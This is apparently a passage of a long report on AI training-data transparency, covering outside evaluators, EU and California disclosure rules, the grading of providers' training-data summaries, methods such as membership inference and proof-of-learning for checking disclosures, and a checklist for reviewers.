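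Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have a regulator's authority, whereas METR's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some things unread. He offers no measurements, but the concern is sensible, and METR should say which areas it had no time to examine.

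### Whether regulators are ready

In May 2026 the European Commission was still trying to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had prompted widespread concern about cyberattacks. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without reaching agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute had already tested the model. OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission had not decided which of its bodies would use it and gave no details of how it would keep the access secure.

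The Commission has been able to demand information and access since August. Its powers concern models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The Commission also needs engineers who can interpret training logs. It can appoint outside experts, but they will come from the same small group that developers want to hire.

Confidential information can leak from developers as well as regulators. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. In 2025 a spreadsheet turned up in an open online folder, listing more than 120 websites that workers helping to fine-tune Claude could use and over 50 that they had to avoid. The data-labelling firm Surge AI reportedly created it (Tom's Guide, *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*). A regulator therefore has to consider how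 much keeping its own copy would add to the existing risk. Often it needs no copy, because its staff can read the material at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions.

### When the developer leaves something out

All these arrangements depend on the developer telling the recipient what information exists. The Hugging Face reviewers spotted gaps in the transcripts, but outsiders can't spot a missing dataset they have never heard of. Employees can, so Bommasani and colleagues list whistleblower protection beside outside evaluation as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose.

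The American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It is little help if the developer has done something dangerous but legal. Anthropic has proposed a ban on lying about a safety framework, partly so that existing protections would cover employees who expose the lie. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, even when no law has been broken. But many of the people who know most about training data work for contractors such as Surge AI, and a good reporting channel would cover them too.

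Staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an employee who has to guess whether an honest answer could end her career will probably say nothing. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. A written list of what they may not share would make it easier for staff to rely on that encouragement.

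Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying rewards to whistleblowers. Rewards would attract some mistaken or exaggerated reports, so the recipient should check a claim before acting on it. Suppose an engineer in Europe knows that her company's documentation overstates how much hazardous text its filter removed. She can tell the AI Office through its whistleblower tool without sending the filter rules or the documents. The Office can then demand the test results from the company without revealing anything to competitors.

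## Writing a disclosure and checking that it is true

The wording of a disclosure largely determines whether anyone can check it. An engineer can show that her company overstated how much harmful content it filters only if the company has put a figure in writing. If the company had written that it "may filter harmful content", no test result could prove it wrong. The EU's public summary of training data is a good example of how wording matters, because every provider has to fill in the same form.

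### The EU summary, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It does not require details of material that a model only looks up while answering.

| Part of the form | What the provider must state | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Identity | Its name and contact details; exact model versions; any model it modified; EU release date | Nothing of substance |
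| 1.3 Size and type | A size band for each kind of data; types of content; latest date of collection; languages | Exact size; proportions of the mix |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; how it chose parts of one | Names of smaller datasets; size of any dataset |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and what kind; names of other private datasets if publicly known | Licensors; contract terms; names that are not publicly known |
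| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour; collection period; types of site; main domains | Other domains; individual pages |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on chats with the model or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Names of models on the market whose output it used; a description of any others | Amounts; the prompts |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or examples written by people | Most details |
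| 3 Processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Exact filter rules |

The size bands are very wide. For text, they are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so developers with 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens would tick the same box. The dividing lines are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. Open Future had proposed exact figures, and in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* it criticizes the Commission for settling for ranges. The Commission wanted to keep the precise mix of sources secret. Copyright owners lose little from the use of ranges, since they care more about which works a developer used than how many tokens there were, and the AI Office can get the amount from the confidential documentation.

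The rule for public datasets matters more to them. A provider must name a dataset only if, after filtering, it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of the same kind that the provider used. Suppose the provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, which puts the limit at 300 billion. A collection of 100,000 books with 100,000 tokens each comes to 10 billion tokens, or 0.1 per cent. The provider could describe it as "copyright-protected fiction in English" without naming it. The Commission forbids providers to split a dataset to get below the limit, but a collection of books may be below it without being split.

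A provider that scrapes websites must list the top 10 per cent of the domains it used, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a large firm and a small one each scraped 2 million domains, the large firm would list 200,000 and the small one 1,000. A small firm that scraped 12,000 domains would list 600. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The rule also has a large gap, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web pages from that archive doesn't have to list any websites.

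For scraped domains not on the list, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used protected content from a particular site. This would be a membership check for whole websites, but it is voluntary.

Licensed data get the most protection. The Commission reasons that the rights holders are parties to the contracts and so already know about them. A publisher that signed a contract does know about it, but an author whose publisher signed for her may not.

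Some facts that a safety assessor would want have no obvious place on the form. Section 3 covers the removal of illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse, but not the filtering of hazardous but legal biology content. Automatically scored programming tasks, which are important in reinforcement learning, would presumably go under "other sources", where a one-sentence description might be enough.

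The provider must publish the summary by the day it releases the model, on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If later training on more data would change the summary, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added and names the original model.

### One dataset, described twice

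Suppose a provider trained on two snapshots of Common Crawl. It could write this:

> We train on publicly available web data, including Common Crawl. We may filter this data for quality and safety.

Or it could write this, in which all the figures are invented:

> We used the Common Crawl snapshots CC-MAIN-2025-05 and CC-MAIN-2025-08, collected in January and February 2025. Together they held 5.6 billion pages. We kept pages in the official EU languages, which left 3.9 billion. We removed sites on our list of illegal and adult content, and sites whose robots.txt file barred AI crawlers on 1 March 2025, which left 3.5 billion. Removing near-duplicates left 1.4 billion pages, and a quality filter left 0.9 billion, or about 800 billion tokens. We used this data only in pretraining. We do not publish the quality filter's rules or this dataset's weight in the training mix.

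Almost any developer could publish the first version, and nobody could refute it, because "including" allows for any other source and "may" leaves open whether the provider filtered anything.

With the second version, a website owner can look up her pages in Common Crawl's public index. A match shows that the provider started with her page, but not that the page remained after filtering. If she used robots.txt (a file that lists what crawlers may collect) to opt out before 1 March, she knows the provider claims to have removed her site. An auditor can repeat the language filter and check whether about 3.9 billion pages remain.

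A rival learns that the provider used two archives that anyone can download and how many pages were left after each step, but not the quality rules or the proportions of the mix, which are more likely to be secrets. The form makes the size of individual datasets optional, so a provider that considers the last figure sensitive could replace it with "500 billion to 1 trillion tokens" and keep everything else.

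### An architecture entry for a regulator

An entry in the technical documentation for the AI Office can be more specific, because the Office must keep it confidential. The Canadian company with the 400-billion-parameter model could write:

> The model uses an advanced transformer architecture optimised for reasoning and efficiency.

This would not help an investigator. A useful entry might read:

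> The model is a transformer with 124 layers, a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. We trained it from random starting weights. It has about 401.5 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token, and accepts up to 200,000 tokens of input. It does not pass a token through the same layers more than once. We rejected a design that uses a subset of parameters for each token because our trial models were unstable. The model reasons in text before it answers, and we keep that text for 30 days. In reinforcement learning, we scored only final answers, not the wording of the reasoning. The product has one other component, a filter that checks answers before users see them. The number of layers, the width and the trial results are trade secrets.

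The Office can check part of this with arithmetic. By the rule used earlier for GPT-3, the layers contain 12 × 124 × 16,384², or about 399.4 billion parameters. The vocabulary table adds 128,000 × 16,384, or about 2.1 billion, for a total of 401.5 billion. If this did not match the total the company disclosed, the company would have to explain why.

After an incident, the sentences about the filter and the reasoning would probably matter more than the width. The company can reuse most of the entry for business customers if it replaces the exact size with a range and leaves out the parts it marked as secret.

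### How the first summaries scored

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade summaries written on the EU form. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab of Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the research. They split the form into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. Each answer scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions count for more. The scores produce a transparency grade, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness grade, based on whether readers can find, understand and act on it.

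Optional fields are graded as compulsory to reward providers that do more than the minimum, so a provider can lose marks without breaking the law. One person graded each summary and a second checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, but checking another person's grades is a weaker test than having two people grade separately.

By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found four summaries from smaller developers but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the form but lacked its title.

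| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Apertus team filled in every field, noting any that did not apply. Bielik's developers lost marks for sending readers to other documents for their list of public datasets. In the Phi document, Microsoft answered a question about its data sources by saying that it follows the law on personal information, and it left out the section on user data.

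In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same three researchers argue that if small teams can write a good summary, rich companies can too. They are right about the effort, but small open developers have less to hide, and some have less to report. Bria trained only on licensed data. The form requires very little about such data, so Bria earned an A for usefulness without having to name anyone whose work it had licensed.

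The grades also come from reading the documents, not inspecting any training data, so a high mark for correctness cannot show that a summary is true.

The researchers asked the four developers with labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote up their findings. It accepted the faults and said it would take them into account in its next summary. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. Open Future had complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* in December 2025 that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 had no meaningful summaries.

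### What changed when enforcement began

By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, many more providers had published summaries. AIAL had found 39 and assessed 38 of them, and about 20 were still missing. It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, well below the grades of four of the first five.

Many of the summaries were hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Other summaries did not make clear which models they covered. Google used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries that revealed differences between similar models. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be lawful if one model is a minor modification of the other, but an outsider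 cannot tell whether it is. AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version, so nobody could look up a page as in the example above. None named the websites it had crawled, according to AIAL, although the form requires a list. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, and website owners need that information to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content. In the section on illegal content, xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

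In most of these cases, providers left out information that the Commission had already decided was not too secret to publish. Naming a Common Crawl snapshot does a provider almost no commercial harm, though it may help someone sue. The list of domains is more sensitive, but the form already limits it to the largest sources.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* now covers 64 summaries. Readers still have no official place to find them. Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office create a central portal with an online form. In the meantime, *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* has collected the providers' answers in one dataset, with a row for each field, so readers can compare them.

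### What companies told California

AB 2013 sets no standard form for disclosures. Shen and colleagues recount that the bill at first required "a description" of the data, and that legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after opponents objected that the bill was technically difficult and protected trade secrets poorly.

OpenAI responded with a short document that lists publicly available data, data from partners, synthetic data, and information from users, trainers and researchers. The company also says that it takes steps to reduce personal information in its datasets and that users can opt out of having their data used for training. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed that Shen and colleagues found. The company tries to address every topic in the law and gives some details of how it acquired and processed its data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative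 AI services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information.

xAI posted a short summary the day after it sued. The more fully that summary addresses the twelve topics, the weaker xAI's claim that nobody can address them without losing trade secrets.

Anthropic's statement is more useful than OpenAI's because it tells readers how the company acquired its data, which they can compare with court records, contracts and the company's EU summary. If only the statement or only the summary says that a developer trained on users' conversations, a reviewer can find the inconsistency without seeing any data.

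### Why omissions are hard to find

A list of training data can include a dataset that the developer did not use or omit one that it did. Shen and colleagues call these problems of precision and recall. A reviewer with a list of 40 datasets has 40 claims to test, but to find an omitted dataset she has to guess what it might be, and it could be anything on the internet or in a private archive.

Developers also have more reason to leave out datasets than to invent them. Few would gain by claiming a dataset they never used, but a developer that trained on pirated books could avoid a lawsuit by not listing them. AIAL found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. A reviewer could start by asking about those sources, though their absence does not prove that the summaries are false, because some sources may fall below the thresholds.

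Studying the disclosed files more closely will not reveal a dataset that is not among them. The reviewer needs a record that the developer made for another purpose, such as a log of what the training program read. Suppose an undisclosed source supplied 0.1 per cent of the passages in that log. If she draws 3,000 passages at random, the chance of finding at least one from that source is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

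She would still have to notice that the passage belonged to none of the listed datasets, which is easier if the developer kept a source label with every document.

### Testing the model from outside

People without access to the logs can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a text was in its training data. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each token. She does the same with similar passages that cannot have been in the training data. If the model assigns much higher probabilities to the first passage than to the others, she concludes that it was probably trained on that passage.

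The test can wrongly flag a text that was not in the training data if the text is full of common phrases or other authors often quote it. It can also miss a text that appeared there only once. The error rates depend on the model, the length of the text and the cut-off score. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Suppose a test flags 20 per cent of the books that a model trained on and 5 per cent of those it did not. The novelist thinks it equally likely that the developer did or did not use her book. If the test flags it, the probability that the developer used it rises to

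0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 80 per cent.

If she had started with a probability of 10 per cent, a positive result would raise it only to about 31 per cent. A negative result changes her estimate very little, lowering a probability of 50 per cent to about 46.

A newspaper with 1,000 articles could learn much more from the same test. The test would flag about 50 articles if the developer had used none of them, and about 200 if it had used all of them. Chance would hardly ever produce such a difference. But the newspaper needs a fair comparison. If it compares its old articles with ones it published after the model's training ended, the scores may differ simply because the news has changed.

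Someone who expects developers to copy her work can plant a canary in it, a passage that appears nowhere else. If a developer's model later shows traces of the canary, she has strong evidence that the developer used her text or a copy of it. Shen and colleagues explain that it is difficult to make a canary that has a detectable effect on the model and that the developer cannot easily remove.

Data attribution estimates which training documents most influenced a model's output, for example by calculating how the output would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. This can help a reviewer test whether a suspected dataset is missing from the list. But it usually requires the model's weights, and it can rank only documents the reviewer already has.

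Even a direct search of the files can mislead. A developer could have another model paraphrase a novel, train on the paraphrase, and truthfully report that no long passage from the novel is in its data. So a reviewer should also ask how the developer transformed the material it collected.

### Proving which data produced the weights

Cryptography offers a stronger kind of evidence in principle. Shen and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer commits to its datasets before training and later proves that every training step used only those data. A simple version would work like this:

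1. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the complete dataset and publishes it. Changing a single character would change the fingerprint.
2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between.
3. The reviewer picks some of these intervals at random, reruns the training from the saved weights with the recorded data, and checks that she gets the next set of weights.

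In a more advanced version, the developer supplies a mathematical proof that the reviewer can check without seeing the data or the weights. Sealed processors like those Google used for its double-blind test could also certify which data a training program read.

This would be the best way to detect omissions, because training on an undisclosed dataset would change the weights in a way that the committed data could not explain. But it is not ready for frontier models. Advanced proofs require far more computation than the training itself. Reruns on different chips give slightly different results, so the reviewer has to accept small discrepancies, which a dishonest developer might exploit. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 paper by Congyu Fang and colleagues, describes weaknesses in the simpler method.

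The reviewer must also check that training began with random weights. Otherwise the developer could train on pirated books first and start the official record afterwards. Even a perfect proof would show only that certain files produced the model, not that the developer had described them honestly or had permission to use them.

### Logs, bills and contracts

For now, ordinary records are often more useful than tests of the model. Suppose the Canadian company's logs show that its model processed 20 trillion tokens, but the datasets it lists, counting repeated passes, account for only 17 trillion. The missing 3 trillion would have taken

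6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 15 per cent of the computing power used for training. The company may have a good explanation, such as a restarted run. If it has altered the logs to hide the difference, its bills for computing power may give it away.

This method works badly for small omissions. The collection of 100,000 books would account for only 0.05 per cent of the tokens, well within the margin of error. The reviewer would have to search for it by name, question the staff who downloaded data, and look at records of deleted files.

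A reviewer can confirm most statements about the supply chain only by checking documents and speaking to people. A licence should cover the dataset, allow AI training and have taken effect before the developer used the data. Payment records can show what a contractor received, but the reviewer may have to speak to the workers to learn what the contractor paid them.

### The enforcement gap

A claim that someone could check may still go unchecked. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what regulators do to make them disclose it accurately. Their main evidence is from American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model.

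In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food and found that the labels on 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Federal law lets competitors sue, but not consumers. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice, while another federal agency was investigating POM's own health claims.

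The comparison is discouraging for AI, because nobody can measure the sources of a model's training data the way a laboratory measures the vitamins in a carton of juice. But regulators have thousands of food products to check and only a few dozen developers of large models, so a small team could examine every important summary each year. Shen and colleagues also note that Mexico appears to enforce its food labels more strictly, so the American experience is not inevitable.

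One recommendation is that a disclosure law give one agency clear responsibility, provide enough money and staff, and set penalties in proportion to the harm. AB 2013 does none of these things. A developer that trained on pirated books has a financial incentive to leave them out of its disclosure. It might face a $2,500 penalty for a misleading page, whereas Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its copies of such books.

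The EU does better, with one responsible body, the AI Office, and large fines. The office can easily find missing summaries and empty fields, which anyone can see, but it will be less effective against false statements unless it sometimes demands the underlying records. The Commission has said it will not check summaries work by work, but it could audit a few entries at random, without developers knowing in advance which ones.

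### A checklist for reviewers

A member of the public can do the first four of these checks. The rest require access to the developer's records.

1. Find the exact model version, the date of the disclosure and any earlier version. Check that every model on sale has a disclosure.
2. Mark every "may", "some", "including" and "such as", and ask the developer for a definite statement.
3. For each named dataset, look for the version, dates of collection, size after filtering, and stage of training.
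4. Compare the disclosure with the developer's other public statements, court records and complaints from rights holders. Note any source that appears in only one of them.
5. Recalculate the EU thresholds for public datasets and scraped domains from the developer's full inventory.
6. Add up the tokens from all listed datasets, allowing for repeats, and compare the total with the training logs and the computing bills.
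7. Draw a random sample from the training logs, not from files that the developer selected, and trace each passage to a listed source.
8. Search for datasets that other developers have used unlawfully, including in material that the developer downloaded and later deleted.
9. Match each licence to the dataset, the permitted use and the date of training.
10. For architecture, check that the layers, width and parameter count agree, and ask which components the product has, whether people can read the model's reasoning, and what the training rewarded.
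11. Interview the people who collected and filtered the data without their managers present.
12. Sort the developer's claims into those you confirmed, those you found to be wrong and those you could not check, and publish all three lists.
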